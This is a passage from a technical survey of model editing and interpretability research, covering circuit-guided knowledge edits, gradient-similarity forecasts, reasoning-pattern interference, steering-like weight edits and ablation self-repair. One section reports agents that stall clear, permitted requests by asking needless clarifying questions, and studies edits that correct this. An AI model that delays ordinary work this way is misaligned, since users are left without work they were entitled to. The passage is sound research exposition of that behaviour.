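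MCircKE first joins the original facts into one question, such as who is the head of state of the country where the football coach Fernando Santos is a citizen. It pairs this question with a corrupted version about Lionel Messi, then scores every connection in the model using edge attribution patching, with gradients averaged over five points between the two prompts. It keeps the few thousand highest-scoring connections (4,000 in GPT-2 Large) and trains low-rank corrections only in the attention and MLP matrices that they connect. The training text contains only the new fact, with no reasoning exercises.

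The table shows accuracy on chained questions from the same version of MQuAKE. Yao and colleagues ran the tests in the first three rows, and Zhao and colleagues ran the tests in the other four.

| Model | ROME | Low-rank fine-tuning | CaKE | MCircKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 15.5% | 24.6% | 57.1% | – |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | – | 50.2% | 63.3% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.8% | 25.9% | 63.1% | – |
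| GPT-2 Large | 15.0% | 24.1% | 35.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 12.5% | 25.6% | 40.5% | 49.0% |
| GPT-J | 23.2% | 9.8% | 56.3% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.0% | 31.2% | 35.4% | 46.2% |

MCircKE beats CaKE in all four of its own comparisons, but by only 3 points in GPT-J. On Qwen2.5-7B, CaKE scored 63% in its developers' tests but 35% in Zhao and colleagues' rerun, while ROME rose from 9% to 39%. The two studies must have set up the model or the test differently, so MCircKE's lead on this model may not hold under other conditions.

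An experiment on 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large gives the better evidence that the circuit matters. Editing along the circuit gave 68% accuracy on chained questions, compared with 39% for updating the whole model, 26% for updating all the MLPs and 15% for updating a random set of connections of the same size. In earlier studies, by contrast, direct edits worked almost equally well in many places. Location mattered less for single-step questions here too, with 59% for the MLPs alone and 73% for the circuit. Keeping only 100 to 300 connections also left single-step accuracy at about 62%, while accuracy on four-step questions fell to about 25%.

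However, MCircKE finds its circuit with a question that chains the same facts as the test, so the editor has to know in advance which consequence matters. An edit to Santos's citizenship might change the model's answer about his country's head of state but not its answer about the official language, and the published scores don't separate the two. A useful experiment would be to find the circuit with one chain and test the edit on another. Zhao and colleagues found that circuits for different questions overlap far more than chance, which gives some reason to think the edit would work on both.

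Neither method comes close to making the consequences of an edit follow reliably. With CaKE, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 90% of single-step questions correctly, but its accuracy was about a third lower when it had to combine facts. Zhao and colleagues tested only one edit at a time, and thousands of edits might interfere with each other where their circuits share heads. Both studies also concentrate on answers given without written reasoning. Writing out the steps would turn a chained question into a series of simpler ones, though Yao and colleagues note that models can still be inconsistent between steps.

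### Forecasting which related facts will move

Qin and colleagues proposed a measure that a researcher can compute before making an edit. For the edited fact, they calculate how the probability of the answer would change with each of the model's weights, which gives a gradient. They do the same for a related fact and take the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

$$\text{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

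Here $q_x$ and $a_x$ are the question and answer for the edited fact, $q_y$ and $a_y$ are those for the related one, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. A small step against the first gradient makes the old answer less likely. To a first approximation, it changes the probability of the related answer by

$$\Delta P(a_y \mid q_y) \approx -\eta\,\nabla_\theta P(a_x \mid q_x)\cdot\nabla_\theta P(a_y \mid q_y)$$

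where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Take a model with just two weights, and invented gradients of (3, 4) for "a Siamese is a cat", (4, 3) for "a Siamese meows" and (4, −3) for "a Siamese has four legs". The cosine is 0.96 for the first two, so weakening "cat" also weakens "meows". It is 0 between "cat" and "four legs", so the legs should be safe. A real edit is much larger than one small step, and ROME doesn't follow the gradient of the whole model, so how well this works is an empirical matter.

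Qin and colleagues tested gradient similarity on RippleEdits with ROME and MEMIT in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2-7B. For facts that should change, its correlation with how well the change carried over was as high as 0.85. The data points formed two clusters, which the researchers attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. The measure may therefore be better at separating facts that change from facts that don't than at predicting how much they change.

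Gradient similarity also helps explain some wrong answers. After an edit that made DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, models tended to answer "Syria" when asked which language he speaks. The gradient for that wrong answer was more similar to the edit's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was. Gradients for a fact and its negation were also very similar, and the models answered "Syria" when asked which country DiCaprio was not a citizen of. In Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, the gradients for the same fact in the two languages were nearly at right angles, and edits made in one language mostly failed in the other.

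So a high similarity predicts that an answer, such as whether the Siamese meows, will change, but not that the new answer will be correct. The researcher also has to think of the related questions first, since the measure can only score the questions it is given. And it did not work for facts that should stay the same, such as the Siamese having four legs. Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation on the two RippleEdits tasks that check for unwanted changes.

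## Editing a pattern of reasoning and forecasting its side effects

Suppose a model has stored the fact that a brain aneurysm shows up on a scan as bleeding or swelling, but infers from the absence of bleeding that there is no aneurysm. The stored fact is correct, but the inference leaves out the possibility of swelling, and the model may make the same mistake about engines or tax law. An edit that corrects the inference should carry over to every question of this form, whatever the subject. Its side effects are likely to fall on other forms of inference, such as the valid step from "no bleeding and no swelling" to "no aneurysm".

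### Using one circuit to repair another

Researchers can use a circuit they have traced on one task to find what is going wrong on another. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tried this with GPT-2 Medium in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They started with a circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Inhibition heads in the middle layers attend to the repeated name, John, and stop later heads, called mover heads, from copying it. The mover heads then copy "Mary".

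In the other task, the prompt lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of these questions correctly. The two circuits shared about 78% of their heads, but the inhibition heads did little on the colour questions, so nothing stopped the mover heads from attending to the wrong colours. The researchers forced four middle-layer heads to attend to the wrong colours, as they would have attended to "John". Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads changed their attention as expected from the name circuit.

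This was a good forecast of the target behaviour, the direction of the change and the components that would respond. The edit is of limited use as a repair, because someone has to specify the wrong colours for the heads, and anyone who can do that already knows the answer.

### Strengthening the components behind a correct step

A lasting repair has to work on questions whose answers the researcher doesn't know. In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned selected components of four open models on school mathematics problems. Most of the models' mistakes on these problems were in logic, not arithmetic.

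The solutions are long, so the researchers first had to find where each incorrect one goes wrong. They collected a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem from the same model. They then gave the model longer and longer openings of the incorrect solution and had it complete each one with its most likely words. The pivotal token is the one whose addition turns the final answer from right to wrong. In a problem about absent pupils, the two solutions first differed in a punctuation mark, which had no effect on the answer. The pivotal token came later, after "6 girls were absent, but", where continuing with "the" led to the right answer and "no" led to a wrong one.

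The next step finds the components that favour "the" over "no" at that point. Each attention head and MLP neuron gets a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1, which scales its output $h$:

$$h \leftarrow (1+m)\,h$$

A mask value of 1 doubles the output, and a value of 0 leaves it unchanged. Training adjusts the masks to raise the logit of the correct continuation relative to the wrong one, with a penalty that keeps most masks at zero. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned only the selected components on the same pairs of continuations.

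The table gives accuracy on new versions of the problems. "All components" is the same fine-tuning without the selection step. LoRA used a larger set of training problems from the same benchmark.

| Model | Before | Selected components | All components | LoRA | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 57.9% | 1.59% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 0.17% |
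| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 74.6% | 0.25% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 79.7% | 0.44% |

The weakest model gained the most, 11.4 points. But selecting components made little difference to accuracy, because fine-tuning everything gave results within about a point in all four models. The choice of token mattered more. When the researchers used the first token that differed between the two solutions, the gains from fine-tuning selected components shrank to between 2.6 and 4.1 points.

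Selection could still have limited the side effects, so Prakash and colleagues also ran four tests of general ability, mostly of factual knowledge. Fine-tuning on the pivotal tokens lowered no score by more than 0.6 points, with or without selection. Selection helped most when the tokens were poorly chosen. In Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuning all components on the first differing tokens lowered the score on a trivia test by 4.0 points, while fine-tuning only the selected components lowered it by 0.4 points.

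These tests are a weak check on an edit to reasoning. If the selected components are also used in other kinds of deduction, the edit would damage those too, and a trivia test would probably miss it.

### Generality and locality for a form of inference

In *Reforming the Mechanism*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly measured how an edit affects other kinds of deduction. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ContextHub, a set of logic questions built from templates, where each answer is true, false or undetermined. In one template, the rule is "A or B implies C", C is false, and the question is whether B is true. In a geography version of this template, uplift or erosion always produces tall, steep mountains, an area has no such mountains, and the question is whether erosion has shaped it. Another version uses nonsense strings.

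Lei and colleagues treat each template as a separate reasoning pattern. They edit the model on a single question and then measure two things. Generality is the model's accuracy on the other questions with the same pattern. Locality is the share of questions with other patterns that the model answered correctly before the edit and still answers correctly afterwards. (Their printed formula for locality counts every question with another pattern. But the unedited model gets only 61% of the easiest questions right, so locality scores above 90% make sense only for questions it could already answer.)

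An edit that did nothing would therefore score 61% for generality and 100% for locality at the easiest level. With ordinary fine-tuning, a higher learning rate made the edit carry over to more questions with the same pattern but also broke more answers on other patterns.

A high generality score is convincing only when locality is also high. Changing the subject of a question doesn't change what follows from its premises, so all questions with the same pattern have the same answer. An edit that merely made the model output "false" more often would therefore raise generality for the mountain pattern without improving the model's reasoning about "or". It would also lower locality, because the model would get worse at patterns with other answers.

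### Circuit distance and the interference law

To explain why some patterns suffer more than others, the researchers compared the patterns' circuits. They used edge attribution patching to estimate how much each connection in the model contributes to the right answer, averaged these estimates over several questions with the same pattern, and kept the highest-scoring connections as the circuit. If $w_i(e)$ is the score of connection $e$ for pattern $i$, one measure of the distance between two circuits is

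$$d(i,j) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \min\big(w_i(e),\,w_j(e)\big)}{\sum_e \max\big(w_i(e),\,w_j(e)\big)}$$

In an invented example, three connections have scores of 3, 1 and 0 for one pattern and 2, 1 and 1 for the other. Adding up the smaller score for each connection gives 3, and adding up the larger gives 5, so the distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Identical circuits have a distance of 0, and circuits with no connections in common have a distance of 1.

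Lei and colleagues describe two further measures as complementary to this one. The first divides the sum of the absolute differences, $|w_i(e)-w_j(e)|$, by the same denominator. In the example, that gives 2/5, or 0.4 again. It will always agree with the original measure, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, because the absolute difference between two numbers is the larger minus the smaller. The second is different because it treats each circuit as weight spread over the model's connections and calculates how far the weight would have to move to turn one circuit into the other.

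The researchers then fine-tuned the model on a few questions with pattern $i$ and measured the interference with pattern $j$:

$$\Delta_{i\to j} = \big|\,\text{accuracy on } j \text{ after the edit} - \text{accuracy on } j \text{ before}\,\big|$$

Interference was larger between patterns with closer circuits. This relationship, which the paper calls the Circuit-Interference Law, held for every distance measure and across different random seeds, amounts of editing and subsets of the data.

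### Separating the circuits before the edit

If overlapping circuits cause the side effects, pulling them apart first should reduce them. The researchers' method, REdit, trains the model to do this before anyone edits it. The training takes the connection scores from two groups of questions with the same pattern and makes them more alike, while making the scores for different patterns less alike. For each group, it minimises

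$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{s_{+}/T}}{e^{s_{+}/T}+\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where $s_{+}$ is the similarity to another group with the same pattern, each $s_j$ is the similarity to a group with a different pattern, and $T$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss reacts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $s_{+}$ is 0.9, two other patterns have a similarity of 0.7, and $T$ is 0.1. The loss is 0.24. If the similarity to the other patterns falls to 0.5, the loss drops to 0.04.

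Changing a model's circuits could easily ruin the answers it already gets right, so REdit includes two protections. One penalises changes in the model's probabilities on questions it answers correctly. The other removes some or all of the part of each training step that would change the loss on the current questions. REdit also uses a form of meta-learning, in which the model takes several training steps on each of several batches and then moves towards the average of the results. This should help the separation extend to patterns outside the training set. After this training, an ordinary low-rank edit makes the intended correction.

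The table shows the results for the easiest questions. BIMT is an older method that trains a network to keep its functions in separate modules. Here, the same low-rank edit is applied after BIMT training.

| Editor | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 60.7% | – |
| LoRA | 63.8% | 84.9% |
| ROME | 67.8% | 89.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 67.9% | 87.0% |
| BIMT, then LoRA | 72.2% | 61.5% |
| REdit | 74.1% | 94.3% |

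Plain LoRA gains 3 points on the target pattern over the unedited model and breaks 15% of the model's correct answers on other patterns, while REdit gains 13 points and breaks 6%. REdit's advantage is smaller on harder questions. At the hardest level, its generality is 55.0%, compared with 54.2% for AlphaEdit and 45.1% for the unedited model, and its locality is slightly worse than ROME's.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from separating the circuits. Removing either protection lowered locality on the easiest questions to about 90%, roughly the same as ROME's. No experiment used both protections without separating the circuits, so the effect of the protections alone is unknown. The training also made the model somewhat more accurate before any edit, especially on the easiest questions, and this gain counts towards generality even though the edit didn't cause it.

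The separation extended to new patterns. When the researchers trained on only 20% to 80% of the patterns and tested edits on the others, generality and locality were still better than without the training. REdit also beat the other editors on school mathematics problems, where each problem template counts as a pattern, although every method did worse there than on logic.

### What the law can forecast

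A researcher can measure circuit distance before making an edit, as with gradient similarity, and the law then gives an expected amount of interference. Suppose the fitted line is

$$\Delta = 0.20 - 0.25\,d$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the forecast for two patterns at a distance of 0.4 is a change of 0.10 in accuracy. If the model answers 70% of questions with the second pattern correctly before the edit, its accuracy on them should be either 60% or 80% afterward.

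The law can't distinguish improvement from harm, because interference is an absolute value. This matters more for reasoning than it might for facts, since correcting one inference could plausibly improve a related one. Researchers can use the forecast to decide where to look for side effects, but not to tell whether to expect harm. The measure can also miss changes entirely, since interference is zero if an edit breaks as many answers as it repairs.

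Lei and colleagues also describe interference as proportional to the overlap between circuits, which is a stronger claim than their analysis supports. Proportionality would mean that patterns with no overlap never interfere with each other, but a fitted line with its own intercept allows for some interference even at zero overlap.

Patterns with similar circuits may also be similar in other ways that account for the interference, such as having the same answer. The connection scores measure the effect on the right answer, so the circuits of two patterns whose answer is "false" probably both include connections that promote the word "false". Editing one of them could change how likely the model is to answer "false" to any question. The circuits would then be close and the interference large even if the two patterns shared no reasoning. Comparing only pairs of patterns with different answers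 would help to rule this out.

Separating the circuits comes closest to an experimental test of the law. After the training, circuits for different patterns were further apart and interfered less, while edits carried over more within a pattern, as the law implies. But the same training also included protections meant to keep other answers unchanged, so the greater distance may not be the cause.

The number of patterns is also small. The easiest level has 360 questions, 60 per pattern, so it covers only six patterns. These form 30 ordered pairs, many of which share a pattern. All the evidence for the law comes from one model and one family of logic questions. A more demanding test would fit the line on some patterns, then use it to predict the interference, including its direction, between patterns the researcher had not yet edited.

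### Heads that different relations share

Any forecast based on overlap also depends on how well the circuits represent what the model uses. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) found that separate searches can return different lists of heads with much the same function. They studied a copying error in Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is" makes "Tokyo" more likely as the second answer, although the first sentence is irrelevant to that answer.

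The researchers wrote such prompts for 19 relations in four families: association, attribute, part–whole and taxonomy. For each relation, they used learned masks to find the 80 of 1,024 attention heads whose removal best restored the model's preference for the right answer. They scored each set of heads by the share of the lost preference that removing it restored, the same calculation as the sufficiency score for activation patching.

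The results fell between those expected if each relation had its own copying mechanism and those expected if all relations shared one. Heads worked best on the relation used to find them, scoring 0.51 above the average for that relation. They scored 0.07 above average on other relations in the same family and 0.05 below average on relations in other families.

The table shows how well different searches worked on average and on taxonomic relations.

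| Heads disabled | All relations | Taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Found on a mixture of all relations | 1.46 | 1.53 |
| Found on the tested relation | 1.40 | 1.36 |
| Found on the tested relation's family | 1.31 | 0.94 |
| Family heads without the shared ones | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Heads found on a mixture of all relations did slightly better than heads found on the tested relation itself. For taxonomy, the heads from the mixture did much better than heads found on taxonomic relations as a group. Most of the effect came from heads that separate searches found repeatedly. A set of 80 of these scored 1.35, compared with 0.08 for 80 heads that the searches rarely found.

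If someone searched for heads using only taxonomic prompts and then edited them, the edit would probably also change how the model copies the names of capital cities. This is an inference, because Zheng and Shi disabled heads temporarily and didn't edit weights. The heads drive the copying of an irrelevant answer. The experiment gives no evidence that they also determine a place's capital or whether an animal is a mammal, and those computations may overlap more or less than the copying does. Scores above 1 further complicate the prediction, since they mean that disabling the heads favoured the right answer more strongly than removing the distracting sentence would have.

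### Forecasts written down before the edit

A law fitted after the edits may describe only those edits. To guard against this, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) recorded their predictions before evaluating each edited model in *Human Interventions as Labels*. They studied unnecessary questions from agents. An agent is given a workspace with three items and an instruction such as to ship the draft addressed to Sam. If exactly one item fits the description, the agent should act, but many models ask which draft the user means. The comparison required models that asked unnecessary questions but sometimes acted directly, and only five of the thirteen candidate model families did both.

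The researchers first looked for the decision in the residual stream. They trained a classifier to predict from the activations whether the model would ask a question, and took the direction the classifier used. They chose the layer and strength on other examples, then moved the activation along that direction at the last token of the prompt. In all five families, this turned most unnecessary questions into actions. In the two models for which they report the figure, the action was nearly always on the right item.

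Random directions almost never had this effect, but they were tested only with a weaker version of the treatment. At that strength, the fitted direction itself changed only 12% to 20% of the decisions in four of the five models, so the comparison is less impressive than it looks.

Locating the decision to ask for clarification also ruled out a failure to recognize clear requests as the cause. In four of the families, the activations correctly encoded that the request was clear even when the model asked for clarification. In the two models where the researchers shifted this encoding in either direction, the decision almost never changed. An edit that improved the model's ability to detect ambiguity would therefore not have addressed the cause.

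The researchers then tried to make the correction permanent. For each model, they trained two low-rank edits on the same data, one confined to the layers where the direction had worked and one across all layers. They set the requirements for success beforehand and wrote down whether they expected each edit to meet them. An edit had to at least halve both the number of corrections a simulated supervisor needed to make and the supervisor's overall workload. It could remove no more than about 10% of useful questions and lower the score on a general test by no more than 5 points.

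| Model | Decisions changed by steering | Edit to the located layers | Edit to all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97% | passed all three runs | failed all three |
| Gemma-2-2B | 83% | failed | passed |
| OLMo-3-7B | 72% | failed | passed |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 95% | failed | failed one run of three |
| Phi-4 | 100% | varied between runs | passed |

In Qwen2.5-3B, the located edit met every requirement, while the edit to all layers removed too many useful questions. Two more training runs with new random seeds also passed, one of them narrowly. In three other model families, the located edit failed even though steering at the same location had worked well, and the edit to all layers mostly succeeded.

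Zavattari and colleagues tried to predict from the model's internals which edit would succeed. One candidate predictor was the angle between the direction for the decision and a direction for question style, which they obtained by telling the model either always or never to ask. The two directions were nearly at right angles in Qwen, where the located edit worked, and much closer together in Gemma, where it failed. Another candidate was the depth of the layer that controlled the decision.

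The researchers' first prediction rule failed on the first new model family they tried. They revised it and recorded the new predictions before running the next models, but the revised rule failed on the model they had chosen in advance as the deciding test. They didn't fit a third rule because they had agreed beforehand on when to stop. They acknowledge that nobody outside the project witnessed the predictions, but because the predictions turned out wrong, there is little reason to doubt when they were made.

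The forecasts about steering held up in every family, but those about lasting edits at the same place did not. One likely reason is that steering changes one number at one token, while the fine-tuned layers also affect prompts where the model should ask. Five models are too few to show that no rule exists, but a researcher who had seen only the Qwen results would have drawn the wrong conclusion about most of the others.

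### A weight edit that works by steering

The effect of a lasting edit is sometimes simple enough to write down exactly. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT published an edit of this kind in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026). They asked GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, better at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the small model's score on a set of 500 competition problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

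On 93% of the problems, the small model got stuck in a loop and repeated itself until it reached the length limit. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes how Astra dealt with this. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. In each pair, one text showed productive reasoning and the other showed the same reasoning stuck in a loop. The difference between the average activations on the two kinds of text gave a direction for looping, $u$.

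Astra then edited the matrices that produce the MLP output in layers 15 and 19. The output is a weighted sum of a matrix's columns, so each column that points partly along $u$ pushes the model towards looping whenever its neuron is active. The edit changes a column $w_j$ to

$$w_j - \alpha\,(u^{\top}w_j)\,u$$

If a column has a component of 0.5 along $u$, setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes it. Setting $\alpha$ to 6 changes it to −2.5, so the column pushes the model away from looping. Astra eventually used this setting for 64 columns in each layer. Applying the edit to every column with $\alpha = 1$ raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9% to 33%, while using a random direction gave 12.5%. The final version reached 55%.

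All the changed columns move along the same direction, so the whole change to one matrix is $\Delta W = u\,v^{\top}$, where $v$ lists how far each column moves. For a token whose neuron activations are $h$, the edit adds

$$\Delta W\,h = (v\cdot h)\,u$$

to the residual stream. This is steering: the vector is always $u$, and only the strength depends on the input. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, and found that training $v$ instead of deriving it from the columns could improve the edit further. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reports a similar result from the other direction. Its edit for the same loops came from gradient descent, and the core of it, four columns, amounts to adding a constant vector.

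ROME's change to a matrix has the same form, since it also adds one fixed vector with a strength that depends on the input. ROME's $v$ is chosen to match one subject, such as Tokyo, while Astra's responds to neurons that are active in loops. The distinction between steering and editing weights is therefore less sharp than it first appears, at least for rank-one changes.

The formula also makes part of the outcome predictable. Before changing any weights, a researcher can record $h$ on a sample of ordinary text and compute $v\cdot h$ to see how strongly the edit will push at each token. Barry chose $v$ in this way, using a standard optimiser to find the smallest set of changes that pushes looping tokens by at least a set amount and productive tokens by almost nothing. No solution met every condition, so the optimiser allowed violations but penalised each one. The resulting edit changed an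 eighth as many weights as Astra's and did about equally well on the competition problems, scoring 51.7% compared with 50.9% in the same tests. Researchers still have to run the edited model to find out what it writes.

Astra also relied on running the model. Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that Astra wrote Python programs and could test the small model on up to 50 batches of text, whereas in some of the other experiments by Takehi and colleagues it had only the raw weights. According to Barry, finding the direction took 15 minutes, and choosing the columns and the strength took about eight hours of trial and error.

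The edit did not teach the model any mathematics. In an independent test described in Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), the unedited model already scored 44% to 52% on the same problems with its long-form "thinking" mode off. If the edit works by stopping loops, it should also help on other tasks where the model loops and do little for a model that doesn't loop. The small Qwen model's score on a test of following instructions did rise, from 21% to 62%, and Astra's attempts on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, raised its mathematics score only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

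## Why the same intervention can give different results

Zavattari and colleagues edited the layers they had located, which corrected one model but failed in three other model families. Results can vary just as much within a single model. An ablation may do little because later layers compensate for it, and a patch may work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Researchers can check for most of these problems before relying on a forecast, often with only a few extra runs.

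### Later layers can undo an ablation

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two measures of how much an attention layer contributes to an answer, using 1,209 factual prompts and a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the answer's logit, which a researcher can calculate from the layer's output without changing anything. The total effect is how far the logit falls when the researcher replaces that output with the layer's output on another prompt and reruns the later layers.

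For most layers and prompts, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect. It ought to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also remove information that later layers use. On one prompt, disabling the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLPs, which lower the logit of the most likely answer in the intact model, also lowered it less after the ablation. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

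Dropout, an earlier explanation, cannot explain the repair in this model because DeepMind trained it without dropout. The technique randomly disables parts of a network during training, so the network learns to work without them.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found similar repair across several model families when they disabled single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the part of a head's lost contribution that doesn't show up as a drop in the final logit. If a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit and disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

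Some of this happens without any other component taking over. Before computing the logits, a model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else in the stream counts for more. If $S$ is the factor before the ablation, $S'$ the factor after it, and $\Delta DE$ the change in the head's direct effect, then for a head in the last layer

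$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right answer has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

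A small number of neurons supply much of the remaining compensation. They normally counteract the head's output, so they have less to counteract when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, the most important of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons involved differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

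Self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated head, mainly makes it harder to predict the size of the ablation's effect. The amount of repair varied so much from token to token that the average is a poor guide to any one prompt. Sometimes the repair was larger than the loss and the model did better without the head, so even the predicted direction can be wrong. A researcher can measure the repair by running the ablation twice on the prompts that the forecast covers, once letting later components respond and once holding them at their original outputs, and taking the difference between the two results.

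Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is a less serious problem for finding circuits, because a few heads matter so much more than the others that they still stand out after later layers have undone part of the ablation. That is reasonable for deciding which heads belong in a circuit, but it doesn't help predict how much editing them will achieve. A lasting edit that weakens a head triggers the same responses, because the later layers receive the same altered stream. Some circuits may be less affected. Rushing and Nanda mention, as an informal observation, that induction heads don't seem to be subject to self-repair, which would help with forecasts about the syllogism circuit in GPT-2 Medium.

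### Written reasoning can go around disabled heads

An answer can also survive an intervention in ways other than repair within a single pass through the model. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) disabled heads in Gemma-4-26B, an open model that takes images as well as text, and compared its direct answers with those it gave after written reasoning.

Each question introduces a made-up word with two example images, and the model has to choose which of two new images the word also fits. In one question, both examples show a small shape, then a large one, then another small one. One new image repeats this size pattern with new objects, and the other reuses objects from the examples but breaks the pattern. The intact model nearly always chose the image with the same pattern.

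The researchers located heads by patching in values from a version of the question with the two choices swapped. They then set the strongest heads to zero. The table shows how often the model chose the image with the same pattern, based on 60 judgements per cell.

| Heads set to zero | Direct answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| The strongest | 86.7% | 100% |
| The three strongest | 50% | 100% |

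The damaged Gemma model scored 50% when it answered directly, no better than guessing, but made no mistakes when it wrote out its reasoning. The direct answers alone therefore don't show that it had lost the ability to match relations. When Minegishi and colleagues read examples of written reasoning on this task, they found that models described the shared pattern in words and then applied it to the two choices. Gemma may therefore be comparing descriptions instead of images, but the researchers did not trace this process.

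It is also unclear what the three heads do. Two of them are in layer 28 of 30, and the patch that identified them changed whether the right answer was A or B. A head that only passes on the finished choice of letter would also have scored highly, and after written reasoning the model could copy that letter from its own text. However, disabling the same heads also lowered Gemma's accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about coloured grids, by more than disabling three random heads did. Because the answers to those puzzles are grids, this is evidence that the heads do more than pass on a letter.

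Some ablations disrupt a model's reasoning even when it writes out the steps. Nguyen and colleagues made written deduction collapse by disabling about 3% of heads, but they had chosen those heads for their effect on decisions within the written reasoning, whereas Minegishi and colleagues chose theirs for their effect on a direct answer. A prediction therefore has to specify whether the model will answer at once or reason first, and each case needs its own test. Repeating the ablation with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning takes little extra work, and it matters because many current models reason in writing by default.

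### Facts that many neurons supply

In self-repair, other components change their output after one is disabled. A model can also still recall a fact after an intervention because many components were already supplying it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, and together they form several paths to the answer.

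Small edits are unreliable because many neurons can contribute to the same association. If someone changes only a few of the neurons that link Tokyo to Japan, the rest still make the model more likely to answer Japan. This redundancy may also partly explain why edits often override a fact without removing it.

Testing neurons one at a time would be misleading here, as it is for heads that do the same work. Switching neurons off cumulatively, starting with the largest contributors, would be more informative because it would show how many must be off before the answer changes. Recording the other neurons' outputs at the same time would show whether they were already contributing or had increased their contribution in response.

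An edit may also change facts other than its target. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the output in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Reversing that neuron's output to change the first fact would probably weaken the second too. This example is compatible with Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, because the neuron adds a single concept, the name John, that more than one fact depends on. Since such neurons are fairly easy to interpret, a researcher could use them to list the facts to check before making an edit.

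### Activations that no input produces

An ablation has to replace the output it removes with something, and the choice of replacement can change the result. Zeros are the most extreme choice, but Rushing and Nanda point out that other replacements can also put a model into states it never normally enters. When they replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M with zeros, the LayerNorm factor shrank on every token they examined, while outputs taken from other text shrank it on 91% of tokens. For another head in the same model, zeros sometimes raised the right answer's logit even though the head had been contributing to it.

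*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows how large the difference can be. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words by copying the word that came next the first time. The researchers grouped words by frequency and searched for circuits separately in each group. They started with the connections that appeared for every group, added those found for only one group, and measured how much accuracy rose. They replaced everything outside the circuit with values from a version of the text without the repetition, with average values, or with zeros. The table gives the gain in percentage points.

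| Model | Values from other text | Average values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 30.4 | 40.1 | 12.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 45.0 | 36.1 | 0.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 51.3 | 42.7 | 0.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75.6 | 14.1 | 0.4 |

In Pythia-1.4B, the added connections seem essential with the first substitute and useless with the last. With zeros as the substitute, the three larger models could hardly do the task, so extra connections were unlikely to help.

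The Gemma experiment also used zeros, so the disturbance itself may have caused some of the fall to 50%. It probably didn't cause all of it, because patching the strongest head with values from another prompt also shifted the model's preference in the expected direction.

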